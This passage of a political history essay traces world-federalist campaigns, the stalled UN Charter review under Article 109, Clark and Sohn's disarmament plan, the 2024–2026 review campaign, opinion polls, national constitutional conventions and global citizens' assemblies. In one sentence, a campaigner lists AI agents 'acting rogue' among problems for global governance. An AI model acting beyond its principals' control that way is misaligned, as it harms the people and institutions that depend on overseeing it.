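The federalists expected to spend the ten years before that vote winning over the United States, and for a while they seemed to be succeeding. In August 1947 Gallup asked Americans whether the UN should become a world government with power to control the armed forces of all nations, including the United States. Of those polled, 56 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against.

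State legislatures had started even earlier. North Carolina endorsed a world federation in 1941, at the urging of a local lawyer, Robert Lee Humber, and by 1950 more than twenty states had passed resolutions of some kind. Six of them, including California, applied to Congress for a convention to amend the US Constitution so that the country could join a world government. This was the Article V procedure that Farmer wanted to use, and it required applications from thirty-two states.

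In June 1949 members of Congress introduced a resolution calling for the development of the UN into a world federation to be a "fundamental objective" of American foreign policy. Its sponsors included about twenty senators and more than a hundred members of the House of Representatives, about a quarter of the House, among them John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford. The resolution would have expressed the opinion of Congress without having legal force, but no similar proposal had ever had so much support in the legislature of a great power.

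The congressional resolution supporting world federation never came to a vote. A House committee held hearings on it three weeks after President Truman announced, in September 1949, that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. When a Senate subcommittee took up the question in February 1950, the State Department opposed the resolution. The Korean War began that June. Veterans' organisations and the Daughters of the American Revolution campaigned against the federalists, whom they accused of disloyalty, and most of the state legislatures that had endorsed world federation withdrew their resolutions, including California's. In 1952 Congress forbade the State Department to spend money on promoting world government. By then Cord Meyer, the first president of the United World Federalists, had joined the Central Intelligence Agency.

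Most historians put the Cold War first among the causes. Truman committed the United States to containing communism less than three weeks after the United World Federalists formed. The historian Lawrence Wittner adds that the Soviet Union was sponsoring its own peace campaigns, which made independent ones look suspect. Yoder pays more attention to the federalists themselves. They were mostly respectable people who did not want to oppose their government during a war, and they supported the UN's intervention in Korea. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 had also given anxious Americans another answer to the Soviet threat that let them keep their army.

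These explanations are compatible, but they don't show how strong the support was to begin with. A legislator risked almost nothing by voting for one of the state resolutions in 1947, but by 1950 he could lose his seat for defending it. If the resolutions had reflected a settled conviction, more of them would probably have survived the first serious campaign against them.

### A conference "at an appropriate time"

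By the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, no powerful government wanted a review of the UN Charter, but no Western one wanted to be seen refusing it. Britain informally showed the Americans a draft that called a conference "desirable" at some appropriate time and left the date to a committee that included all five permanent members (US State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*). The Americans were willing to vote for a conference in principle. An internal State Department paper advised diplomats to find small and middle-sized countries to sponsor the resolution, and to stay out of any debate on what the Charter should say, because the United States had not decided.

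Iraq was one of the sponsors. Its delegate, in the Assembly's record published by the United Nations, argued that the Charter needed reviewing because its authors had written it in wartime, before Germany or Japan had surrendered. (Germany in fact surrendered two weeks after the San Francisco conference opened.)

On 21 November the Assembly resolved by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions, that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed in December, although the Soviet Union voted against it. A committee of all the UN's members was to recommend a date. It kept postponing the question into the 1960s and then stopped meeting, and the conference has still not been held.

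The federalists had won the vote they had been waiting for since 1945, and by a comfortable margin. The result shows how little the first stage of Article 109 guarantees, since governments can support a conference without supporting any particular change, most easily when no date is set.

### Clark and Sohn's plan

Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn had been preparing for that conference. Clark was a New York lawyer who had helped bring in conscription in 1940, and Sohn taught international law at Harvard. Their *World Peace Through World Law* (1958) rewrote the Charter article by article, with long annexes on disarmament, policing, courts and taxes. Unlike the Chicago committee, which had designed a government for most of the world's common problems, Clark and Sohn wanted one that could prevent war and had little power over anything else, though they added an agency to help poor countries develop.

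*World Peace Through World Law* (1958) proposed replacing the General Assembly's system of one vote per country with representation weighted by population. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would each have thirty representatives. Other countries would have fewer, depending on their population, and the smallest would have one each. With the populations of 1958, each American representative would have represented about six million people and each Chinese representative about 22 million. The scheme favoured the United States over China, but it reflected population much more closely than the existing Assembly, where each had one vote, the same as Iceland. It also gave China thirty seats when the government in Beijing had none in the UN. An Executive Council of seventeen members, chosen by the assembly, would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto.

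Disarmament would take twelve years. In the first two, every country would declare its forces and weapons and stop adding to them, while a UN Inspection Service checked the declarations. Each country would then give up a tenth of its declared forces and weapons every year for ten years. A country with 1,000 bombers, for example, would scrap 100 a year until it had none. If inspectors found that a country had not completed one year's cut, the next cut could be postponed. At the end, countries would keep only lightly armed police.

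Under this schedule, no country would have to disarm first, which is a good answer to a problem earlier federalists had left unsolved. Proportional cuts would roughly preserve the balance between rivals from year to year, and a country cheated in the third year would still have most of its weapons.

The inspectors would have to be most accurate in the last of the ten years, when a mistake would be most dangerous and the temptation to hide bombs greatest. Ten hidden nuclear bombs make hardly any difference while both sides have 1,000, but they could be decisive once both sides are supposed to have none.

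Clark and Sohn proposed a world police force that would be built up as national armies shrank. The UN Peace Force would have between 200,000 and 600,000 professional soldiers, with a larger reserve. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of them, so none could easily take the force over. The force would not normally have nuclear weapons, but a separate UN authority would keep some in reserve. The assembly could release them if a country used a nuclear weapon or was about to. The world authority would thus have held the only legal nuclear weapons, and safety would have depended on who controlled them. Clark and Sohn divided that control among more people than the Chicago draft had with its seven Guardians, but a suspicious government would still have examined this part of the plan first.

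The great powers briefly discussed similar ideas. In September 1961 American and Soviet negotiators published agreed principles for complete disarmament in stages, with inspection and a UN peace force, but they could not agree on what the inspectors would be allowed to see. The Americans wanted them to check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed, which the Soviet Union called espionage. Without such checks, nobody could have found the ten hidden bombs. In later editions Clark and Sohn added a second plan, in case revising the Charter proved too hard, for a new disarmament organisation created by a separate treaty.

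### The campaign of 2024 to 2026

The idea of a review conference has recently come back. The UN Charter Reform Coalition started in Nairobi in May 2024, aiming to secure a conference within five to ten years, according to the Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*. It relaunched as the Article 109 Coalition in September 2025, according to *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA* (2025) by the Global Challenges Foundation, which supports the group.

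Some governments also support reviewing the Charter. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, asked for a "comprehensive review" in September 2024, as Democracy Without Borders (2024) reported, and two months later the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for a conference under Article 109. Kazakhstan and The Gambia endorsed the idea in 2025, and Romania did so in 2026. In September 2026 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the Assembly that the Charter should be reviewed, but she did not commit Japan to a conference. The Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government, had called for one in June, according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026).

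At least six governments have asked for a conference to review the Charter, and the campaign needs 129. None of the six is a permanent member of the Security Council, and few if any of them want a federation. Brazil, India and Japan have sought permanent seats for decades, which gives them a reason to reopen the Charter. But under its present wording, each new permanent member could also block later amendments, making a federation harder to achieve.

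In CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026), the coalition's director, Heba Aly, argues for a conference. She lists wars, climate change and AI agents "acting rogue" among the problems that present institutions cannot handle. To people who fear that a conference would weaken existing human rights commitments, she replies that attempts to weaken them in the Assembly have failed to win two-thirds of the votes. This is reassuring about amendments, but Ryan points out that it does not rule out non-binding declarations, which a conference could adopt without ratification.

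Ryan's own argument is more modest and probably more realistic. He accepts that the permanent members may refuse to ratify anything, but argues that a conference could still make them explain their position in public. It could also press countries to observe the Charter's existing rule that a party to a dispute must abstain from certain Security Council votes about it. The existing talks on reforming the Council are hardly a quicker route, since they have gone on since 2009 without producing an agreed package. But a conference of this kind would put pressure on the UN's most powerful members without taking away any of their powers.

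The campaign has a full replacement for the UN Charter to show governments. Experts convened by the Global Governance Forum published it in 2024, and *A Second United Nations Charter* (2026) is the latest version. It would strengthen the General Assembly and add a parliamentary assembly and an Earth System Council for the environment. The Security Council would grow to 25 members and keep its five permanent ones, as the Observatoire du multilatéralisme explains. A companion protocol on finance, summarised by Democracy Without Borders, would have every country contribute the same share of its national income.

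Clark and Sohn began with disarmament and designed their institutions around it, whereas the Global Governance Forum's experts started with the institutions. The Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* (2025) insists that disarmament belongs with the other reforms, but the experts had so far written only a roadmap for it and left the protocols on disarmament and a UN peace force for 2026. Starting with the institutions makes the draft easier for diplomats to discuss, but it postpones disarmament, the subject on which the earlier plans failed.

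### What people say they want

Campaigners can point to more public support than most diplomats would expect. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) provides the most careful evidence, from a survey of about 42,000 people in seventeen countries between 2017 and 2021. The survey randomly divided respondents into groups and varied how it described a world government to each. One group heard no details. Another heard that people would be represented "through free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third heard that the government would have "the right and the power" to deal with problems such as climate change, poverty and war, while national governments kept everything else. A fourth heard both descriptions.

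With every country weighted equally, 48 per cent of respondents supported a world government described without details, and 69 per cent supported the version with both descriptions. Because respondents were randomly assigned a version, the descriptions must have caused most of the difference. Majorities supported the full version in every country except the United States, where 55 per cent opposed it.

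Respondents chose from six answers, three for and three against. There was no neutral answer because its meaning was thought to be unclear. People could skip the question, but hardly anyone did outside Britain and the United States. In the American sample, 31 per cent skipped at least one of the questions on world government.

A later survey, run by a polling company in September 2025, included a neutral option. It asked 117,000 people in 101 countries whether they would support "a citizen-elected World Parliament to handle global issues". Democracy Without Borders' *Global Public Opinion on a World Parliament* (2026) reports that, weighted by population, 40 per cent supported it, 27 per cent opposed it and 33 per cent did neither. Support exceeded opposition in 85 countries, and the other 16 are all democracies. Democracy Without Borders campaigns for such a parliament, but it published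 the unfavourable results too, and it says the figures are only indications.

The following table gives both results, as percentages, for the five countries whose ratification the Charter requires. The world government figures are for the version with both descriptions.

| Country | World government: for | World government: against | World parliament: for | World parliament: against | World parliament: neither |
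|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 45 | 55 | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| Russia | 56 | 44 | 38 | 27 | 36 |
| Britain | 64 | 36 | 25 | 34 | 41 |
| France | 67 | 33 | 29 | 32 | 39 |
| China | 71 | 29 | 37 | 28 | 36 |

The neutral answer probably explains much of the gap between the two surveys, although they also asked different questions in different years, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. Much of the support in the first survey was mild. Of the 71 per cent of Chinese respondents in favour, 39 said "somewhat support" and only 6 said "strongly support". Many mild supporters would presumably choose "neither" if they could. An earlier poll reported in the Global Governance Forum's *Public Support for a World Parliament is Surprisingly Strong and Widespread* used a longer and more attractive description of the parliament, and found that 60 per cent leaned towards it.

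The 2025 survey may also understate support for the parliament, because more than half of its respondents counted as highly educated and the pollsters adjusted the results only for age and gender. Highly educated respondents were almost evenly divided, while those with little education favoured the parliament by 27 points.

The New Zealand pollster David Farrar (2026), in *Who wants a world Parliament?*, suspects that people would answer differently if the question mentioned a parliament that could overrule their own government. Support stayed high when Ghassim and Pauli asked about a government with "the right and the power" to act, which partly meets this objection. But respondents could still imagine that power being used only on others.

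These surveys refute the common claim that ordinary people everywhere reject world government. A politician who proposed one would not face universal hostility at the outset, except perhaps in America. But the surveys are much weaker evidence that people would consent to be governed by one, which includes accepting decisions they had argued and voted against. Someone may want a world government to ban a weapon and still object when its police come to arrest an engineer in their own town. They might also support a world parliament on AI until it ordered their country's leading company to switch off its best model. Neither survey's question mentions such a decision, or the taxes and police that would go with it.

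In much of the world, public consent would not be enough to secure ratification. Chinese respondents were more favourable to a world government than the British or the French, but they cannot vote out a government that refuses to ratify. Americans can, but of the five publics surveyed, only theirs had a majority against the idea.

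## Conventions that governments authorised: Europe, Iceland, Chile and Venezuela

The organisers at Geneva and Denver could attract attendees, but no government had to respond to them. An assembly with official backing has a budget and lawful members, and someone is obliged to deal with its text. The table below gives the terms on which five such assemblies worked. Of their five texts, only Venezuela's took effect as a constitution, and the assembly that wrote it had already begun to take over the state.

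| Body | Who called it | Members | Working time | What the text needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Future of Europe | The EU's governments | 105, mostly parliamentarians | February 2002 – July 2003 | Agreement among the governments, then ratification by all 25 member states | 54.7% against in France, 61.5% against in the Netherlands |
| Iceland's Constitutional Council | Parliament | 25, elected and then appointed | April – July 2011 | Approval by two successive parliaments | 67% in favour in an advisory referendum, but no final vote in parliament |
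| Chile's Constitutional Convention | Voters, after a deal between parties | 155, elected | July 2021 – July 2022 | Referendum | 61.9% against |
| Chile's Constitutional Council | Congress | 51, elected, working from a draft by 24 appointed experts | March – November 2023, including the experts' work | Referendum | 55.8% against |
| Venezuela's Constituent Assembly | The president, then voters | 131, nearly all elected | August 1999 – January 2000 | Referendum | 71.8% in favour |

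### The Convention on the Future of Europe

The European Union (EU) is based on treaties. To change them, its members hold an intergovernmental conference, where ministers and diplomats bargain in private and every government has a veto. The conference that ended at Nice in December 2000 produced voting rules that few people could explain, just as the EU was preparing to grow from fifteen members to twenty-five. A year later the heads of government decided that a convention should prepare the next conference.

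The European Council's *Laeken Declaration on the future of the European Union* (2001) gave the convention a year and a long list of questions. Near the end, it cautiously asked whether simplifying the treaties might lead "in the long run to the adoption of a constitutional text". The convention could submit a set of options or, if its members reached consensus, recommendations. The governments would then take "the ultimate decisions". Gerbet's *The European Convention* explains that the governments did not intend to create a constituent assembly.

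There were no elections to the convention. It had 105 members, of whom 72 were parliamentarians. Each of the fifteen member states and thirteen candidate countries sent one government representative and two members of its national parliament. The European Parliament sent sixteen members, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, sent two. The other three were the chairman, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, and his two deputies. The candidate countries could take part in the debates but could not block a consensus among the member states.

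Giscard stayed in touch with the governments and steered the discussion towards what they would accept. In late 2002 some governments stopped relying on him to judge this. The German and French foreign ministers, Joschka Fischer and Dominique de Villepin, took their countries' seats, and others followed. By the following spring the government representatives were behaving as if the intergovernmental conference had already begun, so Giscard turned to the parliamentarians for support. On 13 June 2003, 98 of the 105 members backed a single, complete draft constitution. The draft went well beyond what the governments had asked for, but the convention never challenged their right to rewrite it.

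The governments kept most of the convention's text. The hardest question was how to count votes in the Council, where ministers pass EU laws. The Nice rules gave Spain and Poland 27 votes each and Germany 29, though each had about half as many people as Germany. The convention proposed that a law should pass if half the states supported it and those states contained 60 per cent of the EU's population. Spain and Poland refused, and a summit in December 2003 ended without agreement. After Spain elected a new government the following March, the leaders settled on 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the population. They also kept one commissioner per country for longer than the convention had wanted, and gave governments a way to halt certain laws on criminal justice and social security.

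All twenty-five countries then had to ratify it, and ten planned referendums. Spain voted first, with 76.7 per cent in favour, according to Eurobarometer's *The European Constitution*. President Jacques Chirac could have asked the French parliament to ratify it, but he called a referendum because early polls suggested an easy win, which would also embarrass the divided Socialists. French voters rejected the constitution on 29 May 2005. Three days later the Dutch rejected it by a wider margin, in a consultative referendum that their parliament had insisted on against the government's wishes.

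Hobolt and Brouard, in *Contesting the European Union?*, compared media coverage with survey data in both countries and found that particular worries about Europe, which the campaigns had made more prominent, mattered more than general discontent. This counts against the popular explanation that voters were punishing their governments. In the Netherlands, Lubbers (2008) found that the belief that the EU threatened Dutch culture had the strongest influence on No votes. Many on the French left thought the constitution would commit Europe to free-market economics, but most of the market rules they objected to were already in force under the old treaties. The convention had copied these rules into the third part of its text, where the governments had allowed it to do "purely technical work on drafting", so it was blamed for policies it had no authority to change.

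In June 2007 the governments gave up the idea of replacing all the treaties with one constitution. The *Draft IGC Mandate* (2007) called instead for a new treaty that would put the innovations of 2004 into the existing ones. The resulting Lisbon Treaty dropped the word "constitution", the articles on the EU's flag and anthem, and the title of foreign minister. It kept the long-term president of the European Council, the stronger European Parliament and the new voting rule, which it postponed until 2014. A press analysis from June 2007, *Concessions, but most treaty changes are only cosmetic* (2007), judged that most of the substance remained. The French parliament ratified the treaty in February 2008 without another referendum. Only Ireland held a referendum on it, voting No that June and Yes in October 2009, after winning some concessions.

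The convention's work mostly became law, but only after the governments removed the features that made it look like a constitution and avoided asking most voters. *Voter Disenchantment in the Aftermath of the 2005 EU Constitutional Referendum* (Ruiz, Linsi and Jaupart, 2023) examines election results from more than 36,000 French municipalities for signs that this did political harm. Places that had rejected the constitution more strongly later had lower turnout, more blank ballots and more votes for parties on the far left and far right. The effects on turnout and blank ballots faded over time. Although the study controls for many local conditions, some of these places may have been losing faith in politics anyway.

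### Iceland

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and protesters blamed the politicians along with the bankers. The country's constitution dated from 1944 and was largely the Danish one with a president in place of the king. Parliament decided to let non-members write a new one.

In November 2010 about 950 Icelanders, most of them chosen by lot, spent a day discussing what the constitution should contain. Three weeks later voters chose 25 delegates from 522 candidates, none of whom could be members of parliament. Turnout was only 37 per cent. The Supreme Court then annulled the election over faults such as numbered ballot papers and flimsy voting booths. Parliament responded by appointing the winners to a Constitutional Council with the same task, which let opponents call them appointees of the governing parties.

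The council published its drafts online as it wrote them and invited comments. Nearly a tenth of the submissions changed the text, a far higher share than in the better-known public consultations in Brazil and South Africa. After four months, all 25 members approved the final draft.

Changing the Icelandic constitution takes a vote in parliament, then a general election, then a second vote in the new parliament. Before starting this process, parliament held an advisory referendum in October 2012. Two-thirds of those who voted wanted the council's draft to be the basis of a new constitution, and 83 per cent wanted natural resources that were not already private to belong to the nation. Turnout was 49 per cent. The natural resources clause threatened the companies that held valuable fishing quotas. The parliamentary session ended in March 2013 without a final vote, though a bare majority of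 members had said they supported the draft. After the April election, the two parties most opposed to it returned to power.

In *Does Popular Participation in Constitution-Making Matter?*, the political scientist Alexander Hudson (2020) compares how drafters in several countries treated the public's suggestions, and concludes that disciplined parties with firm programmes are the least likely to adopt them. Iceland kept parties out of the drafting, which helps explain why the public had so much influence on the text. But the parties still controlled both votes needed to make it law, and most of their leaders had contributed nothing to the text that they would want to defend.

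### Chile

Chile's constitution dates from 1980, when Augusto Pinochet ruled as dictator, though democratic governments have amended it many times. In October 2019 a rise in metro fares set off the largest protests in decades. Within a month most parties had agreed to ask voters whether they wanted a new constitution, and a year later 78 per cent said yes.

The Constitutional Convention had roughly equal numbers of men and women, and reserved 17 of its 155 seats for indigenous peoples. Many members were independents. Each article needed a two-thirds majority, a rule the right had wanted because it expected to win more than a third of the seats. It won 37, fifteen short of a veto, so the left and the independents could write the text without it. Their draft had 388 articles. It declared Chile a "plurinational" state, replaced the Senate with a weaker chamber and guaranteed a long list of social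 rights.

About 6.5 million people voted in the election for the convention. Voting was compulsory in the September 2022 referendum on its draft, and 13 million people took part. They rejected the draft by a wide margin.

The second attempt was much more cautious. Congress set twelve principles that the text had to respect and appointed 24 experts to write a first draft. A committee of lawyers could strike out articles that broke the principles. Voters then elected a Constitutional Council to revise the draft, which needed a three-fifths majority to approve each article. The far-right Republican Party won 23 of the 51 seats and the traditional right won 11, enough together to approve articles without any other votes. They moved the experts' compromise text to the right, and voters rejected that too in December 2023, so the 1980 constitution is still in force.

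Hudson wrote in 2020, with Chile's coming convention in mind, that voters "almost never reject a new constitution". Chileans then rejected two in sixteen months. They gave many reasons, and general distrust of politicians probably contributed both times. But each time, one side had won enough seats to ignore the other and did so, and its draft then needed the approval of a much less one-sided electorate. Supermajority rules did not prevent this, because they force compromise only when the losing side has enough seats to block proposals.

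In *Constraining Constitution-Making*, Chilton, Eyzaguirre and colleagues (2024) tested whether voters care about an assembly's limits, using a survey experiment in Chile before citizens voted on the draft. Most respondents liked the idea of limits on the drafters, but they also supported a proposal to nationalise the mines, which broke those limits. In their fieldwork, the researchers found that political parties had restrained assembly members who wanted to ignore the rules.

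### Venezuela

Hugo Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won Venezuela's presidential election in December 1998 with 56 per cent of the vote. He had promised a constituent assembly, which the 1961 constitution did not provide for. The constitution allowed a "general reform", but that had to go through Congress, where his opponents had a majority. The Supreme Court ruled that he could hold a referendum on calling an assembly, and in April 1999 about 88 per cent voted in favour, on a turnout of less than 40 per cent.

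The court also tried to limit the assembly, ruling that it would have to respect the existing constitution until a new one replaced it. In Elster's theory, this was an upstream constraint. Whether it held depended on who would sit in the assembly.

Voters chose individual candidates, and those with the most votes won, much as in Farmer's bill for the American delegates to Geneva. Chávez's supporters handed out lists of exactly which candidates to vote for, while the opposition split its votes among hundreds of candidates. The government side won more than 90 per cent of the seats with an estimated 52 to 66 per cent of the vote, depending on the counting method.

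When the assembly met in August 1999, it declared that it held original constituent power and could limit or abolish any existing authority. This was Sieyès's doctrine, but in Venezuela the assembly and the head of state were on the same side. Within a month the assembly had declared a judicial emergency, begun dismissing judges and left Congress with only a few minor functions. The Supreme Court accepted the emergency. Its president, Cecilia Sosa, said that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered, and she resigned.

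The assembly finished its draft in about three months. The constitution lengthened the president's term from five years to six, allowed immediate re-election and abolished the Senate. Voters approved it in December. A week later the assembly dissolved Congress and, without voters' approval, named a new supreme court, a new attorney general and a small committee to legislate until elections the next year.

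Landau (2013) argues in *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* that in many countries, preventing a new authoritarian regime or a breakdown of order is more urgent than making drafters deliberate about the common good, the problem that Elster and other theorists have focused on. On this view, the main purpose of the rules is to stop one group from acting alone. Two popular recommendations, a special assembly and extensive public participation, can make matters worse, because a leader with a temporary majority can use them to bypass every institution where the opposition still has seats.

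His other main case is Bolivia, where President Evo Morales's party had a majority in the assembly of 2006 but not the two-thirds it needed. The struggle over the text brought the country close to breakdown before the parties reached a compromise in Congress. In a later exchange, *The Trouble with Constituent Power in Latin America* argues that the rules agreed before the assembly met, though weakened and sometimes broken, plausibly kept Morales from writing the constitution alone.

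The opposing article, *Putting Abusive Constitutionalism and Populism in Perspective*, replies that citizens saw the congresses of Venezuela, Bolivia and Colombia as corrupt tools of the rich. It argues that because people wanted a new constitution to fix Congress, only an elected assembly had the standing to write one. This is a fair explanation of why Venezuelans wanted an assembly, but it doesn't explain why the assembly had to run the country as well as write a constitution, or why so small a majority of votes should have filled nearly all its seats.

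Landau's own proposal also carries a risk, because anyone strong enough to restrain an assembly may choose to replace it. He suggested that the Egyptian army might be helping democracy by restraining the parties that had won the elections after the 2011 revolution. In July 2013 the army overthrew the elected president, and it has dominated Egypt ever since.

Partlett's *The Elite Threat to Constitutional Transitions* examines twenty-one formerly communist countries and reaches conclusions similar to Landau's. Leaders in Belarus and elsewhere used referendums to bypass parliament and entrench themselves. The countries that built lasting limits on power mostly let ordinary legislatures do the drafting, after competitive elections had given them some authority, and often held a referendum at the end. This contradicts Elster's advice to keep legislatures out of the drafting. But countries such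 as Poland and Estonia differed from Belarus in many other ways, including their hopes of joining the EU, so the choice of drafting body may explain only part of their success.

In 2017 Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, called another assembly after the opposition won control of parliament. The assembly sat for more than three years, claimed authority over every other institution and never produced a constitution.

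### Participation or agreement among rivals?

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens. Political scientists have examined much larger samples, but their two main studies seem to contradict each other.

Eisenstadt, LeVan and Maboudi (2015), in *When Talk Trumps Text*, collected 138 constitutions from 118 countries, adopted between 1974 and 2011. They divided the making of each constitution into drafting, debate and ratification, and gave each stage 0 points if leaders controlled it, 1 if control was mixed and 2 if the public had real influence, for a total between 0 and 6. They compared this total with the country's later score on Polity, an index of democracy that runs from −10 to +10. After they allowed for earlier democracy, wealth, region and several other factors, each extra point was associated with a Polity score about 1.2 higher in the first three years and 1.7 higher in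 the next three.

When they separated the stages, openness during drafting mattered most. Openness during debate made no clear difference, and openness during ratification made hardly any. They concluded that a referendum cannot make up for the "original sin" of drafting behind closed doors. In their view, Elster's hourglass model is backwards because it narrows public involvement at the drafting stage.

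The evidence for this result is thin. Only 17 of the constitutions had open drafting, and missing data cut the samples behind the main results to between 63 and 78. The calculation that separates the stages leaves out the regional controls used in the first calculation. Eisenstadt and colleagues used general strikes in the years before each constitution to show that openness causes democracy, and not just that democratic countries are more open. Strikes made open processes more likely, but the method works only if they affect later democracy in no other way. That is hard to believe, because unions strong enough to hold a general strike before a constitution is adopted can also resist a president who violates it later.

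Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer (2018), in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, examined 131 constitutions from 1900 to 2015 that were adopted by democracies or in force mainly under democracy. They found that in 71 cases, at least two independent political groups had to agree before the text could pass. They measured success by an index of liberal democracy from 0 to 1, which covers civil liberties, independent courts and checks on the executive.

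Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer compared the ten years before each process with the ten years after. Where rivals had to agree, the average score rose by 0.270, from 0.234 to 0.504. Where one group could decide alone, it rose by 0.106, from 0.213 to 0.319. The difference of 0.164 between these gains shrinks to around 0.1 when they adjust for the age of the democracy, the decade and population size, and it becomes statistically uncertain when they also adjust for national income. By the eighth year, the difference is no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither referendums nor public consultation had any consistent effect. The published version (2021) kept the main conclusion.

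Their explanation is that a deal between rivals leaves an opposition with a reason to defend the constitution and the strength to do it. The effect fades as the balance of power shifts. But a country in which no party can dictate terms already has some protection against dictatorship, whatever happens in its constituent assembly. Comparing each country with its own past controls for its permanent features, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the agreement from that of the balance of power that made the agreement necessary.

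Part of the dispute is over how to define participation. Eisenstadt and colleagues count drafting as open if citizens had systematic input, the process was highly transparent, or voters had freely elected the drafters for the purpose. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer object that a free election puts representatives in charge, and that assemblies sometimes drafted with no direct public involvement. If much of the benefit of "participation" comes from freely elected drafters, the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Both also find that a final referendum does little by itself.

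Scholars still disagree about how to classify real cases. Eisenstadt and colleagues treat Ecuador's 2008 constitution as a model of open drafting because indigenous groups had so much input. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer group it with Venezuela's, as a constitution written by one dominant political force that also consulted the public. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second better explains why President Rafael Correa, whose movement controlled the assembly, faced so few checks afterwards.

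Hudson went through the records of South Africa's 1996 constitution and found that letters, petitions and public meetings had hardly changed the text, although the assembly's chairman counted more than two million participants. Eisenstadt and colleagues, by contrast, found that citizens had visibly influenced the debate. One opposition member told Hudson that drafters took business groups and traditional leaders far more seriously than "random comments by random individuals". The exercise still taught people about the constitution, and 48 per cent of South Africans felt they had been part of making it. Participation may still help democracy, since people may defend a constitution because they felt included. Hudson's evidence suggests that the benefit comes from people accepting the constitution, and that organisers who promise them a share in the writing are usually promising too much.

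On balance, the evidence for agreement among rivals is stronger, because it comes from comparing countries with their own past and identifies a group able to enforce the bargain. It also fits the four cases better. Venezuela had extensive participation and no need for rivals to agree, while Chile's two bodies consulted widely but left out the people whose votes they later needed.

### Strong ratifiers and weak ones

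Those who can reject a draft constitution can use that power to protect people from a bad text or to protect themselves from a good one. Iceland's parliament could block the council's draft by letting the session end, without having to persuade anyone that the draft was wrong. In Venezuela, the assembly had disabled Congress and the courts before the referendum, so only the voters could still refuse the text. They had to accept or reject it as a whole, while a popular president campaigned for it.

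The chance that at least one state refuses rises quickly with the number that must ratify. If each of the EU's 25 members had a 97 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be 0.97²⁵, or about 47 per cent. With 193 countries, even a 99 per cent chance for each gives only about 14 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, and pressure from the others can persuade a holdout to ratify, as it did in Ireland. A great power would be much harder to press.

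South Africa partly solved this problem. Before the elections of 1994, the parties agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution had to respect, and on a new Constitutional Court to check that it did. The African National Congress then won just under two-thirds of the seats in the assembly, so it needed other parties' votes. In September 1996 the court sent the text back with a list of faults. The assembly corrected them, and the court approved the new version in December. The court had to give reasons for refusing a text, and the assembly could address them without starting again.

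The arrangement worked because both sides feared civil war more than losing a clause, and because the majority obeyed the court when it ruled against them. A world convention on AI would need an equivalent that the strongest governments and companies had accepted before drafting began, when none of them could know which rulings would go against them.

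## The global citizens' assemblies of 2021 and 2026

Electing a world assembly would require help from the governments that run elections, and some of the most powerful would refuse. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery (sortition), which requires a computer and local helpers but no polling stations. Governments have used such assemblies for advice at home for about twenty years. Two have drawn members from the whole world, the first in 2021 on the climate and ecological crisis and the second in 2026 on food and climate. Neither tried to write a constitution, but they offer some evidence on whether people from dozens of countries with no common language can work through a hard question together, and whether governments take notice.

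The political theorist John Dryzek and several colleagues proposed a global citizens' assembly in 2011, mainly because they thought an elected world parliament would fail. *The Global Climate Assembly*, by De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, summarises their argument. The United States might not accept a challenge to its own democratic institutions, and China, which has no competitive national elections, might see world elections as a threat to its sovereignty. Each member would also represent a huge number of people with little in common, who could hardly hold that member to account. Choosing members by lot would require less of both governments, since China would not have to allow campaigning and Congress would not face an elected rival. Dryzek's group also expected randomly chosen citizens to be less bound by national interests.

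### Drawing lots for eight billion people

Nobody has a list of the world's inhabitants, so the organisers of both assemblies drew places by lottery and then looked for people there. A computer used NASA population data to pick one point on the map for each seat, and the chance of picking any small square of land was proportional to its population. A square with 200,000 inhabitants was therefore twice as likely to be picked as one with 100,000. If someone then chose one inhabitant of the square at random, each person in the larger square would be half as likely to be chosen. The two effects cancel out, so everyone on Earth would have the same chance, about one in 79 million for an assembly of 105.

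The organisers then looked for a community organisation near each point to act as host. Mellier and Wilson, who both helped organise the 2021 assembly, report in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that its hosts knocked on doors and approached people in the street to build a pool of candidates. In the second assembly, each host had to recruit five to ten candidates, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*.

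A second draw, run by an algorithm, then picked one candidate from each point so that the whole group would resemble the world's population in gender, age and education. If a plain lottery would have produced too many young men with degrees, the algorithm could pick an older woman from a point where the host had found one. In 2021 the organisers also balanced the group by views on climate change.

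The middle step, in which hosts recruit people, is the weak one. A host meets only a few of the people who live near a point, and can recruit only those who will listen to a stranger and can spare the time. Balancing the group by age and education does not correct for this, because the people who turned the host away may differ from those who agreed in ways nobody recorded. Abraham Jayariyu, a member in 2026, is a leader among the Wayúu people of northern Colombia. His selection may be chance, but hosts who start with people they know would tend to find leaders.

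The organisers of the 2026 assembly also deliberately changed the odds of selection. They limited the number of members from any one country or UN region, required at least sixty countries and slightly favoured the places most exposed to climate change. The 2021 assembly had members from 49 countries, so requiring sixty probably left the largest countries with a few fewer seats. These choices are reasonable, but no voter or government had authorised the organisers to make them.

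### What a hundred people can represent

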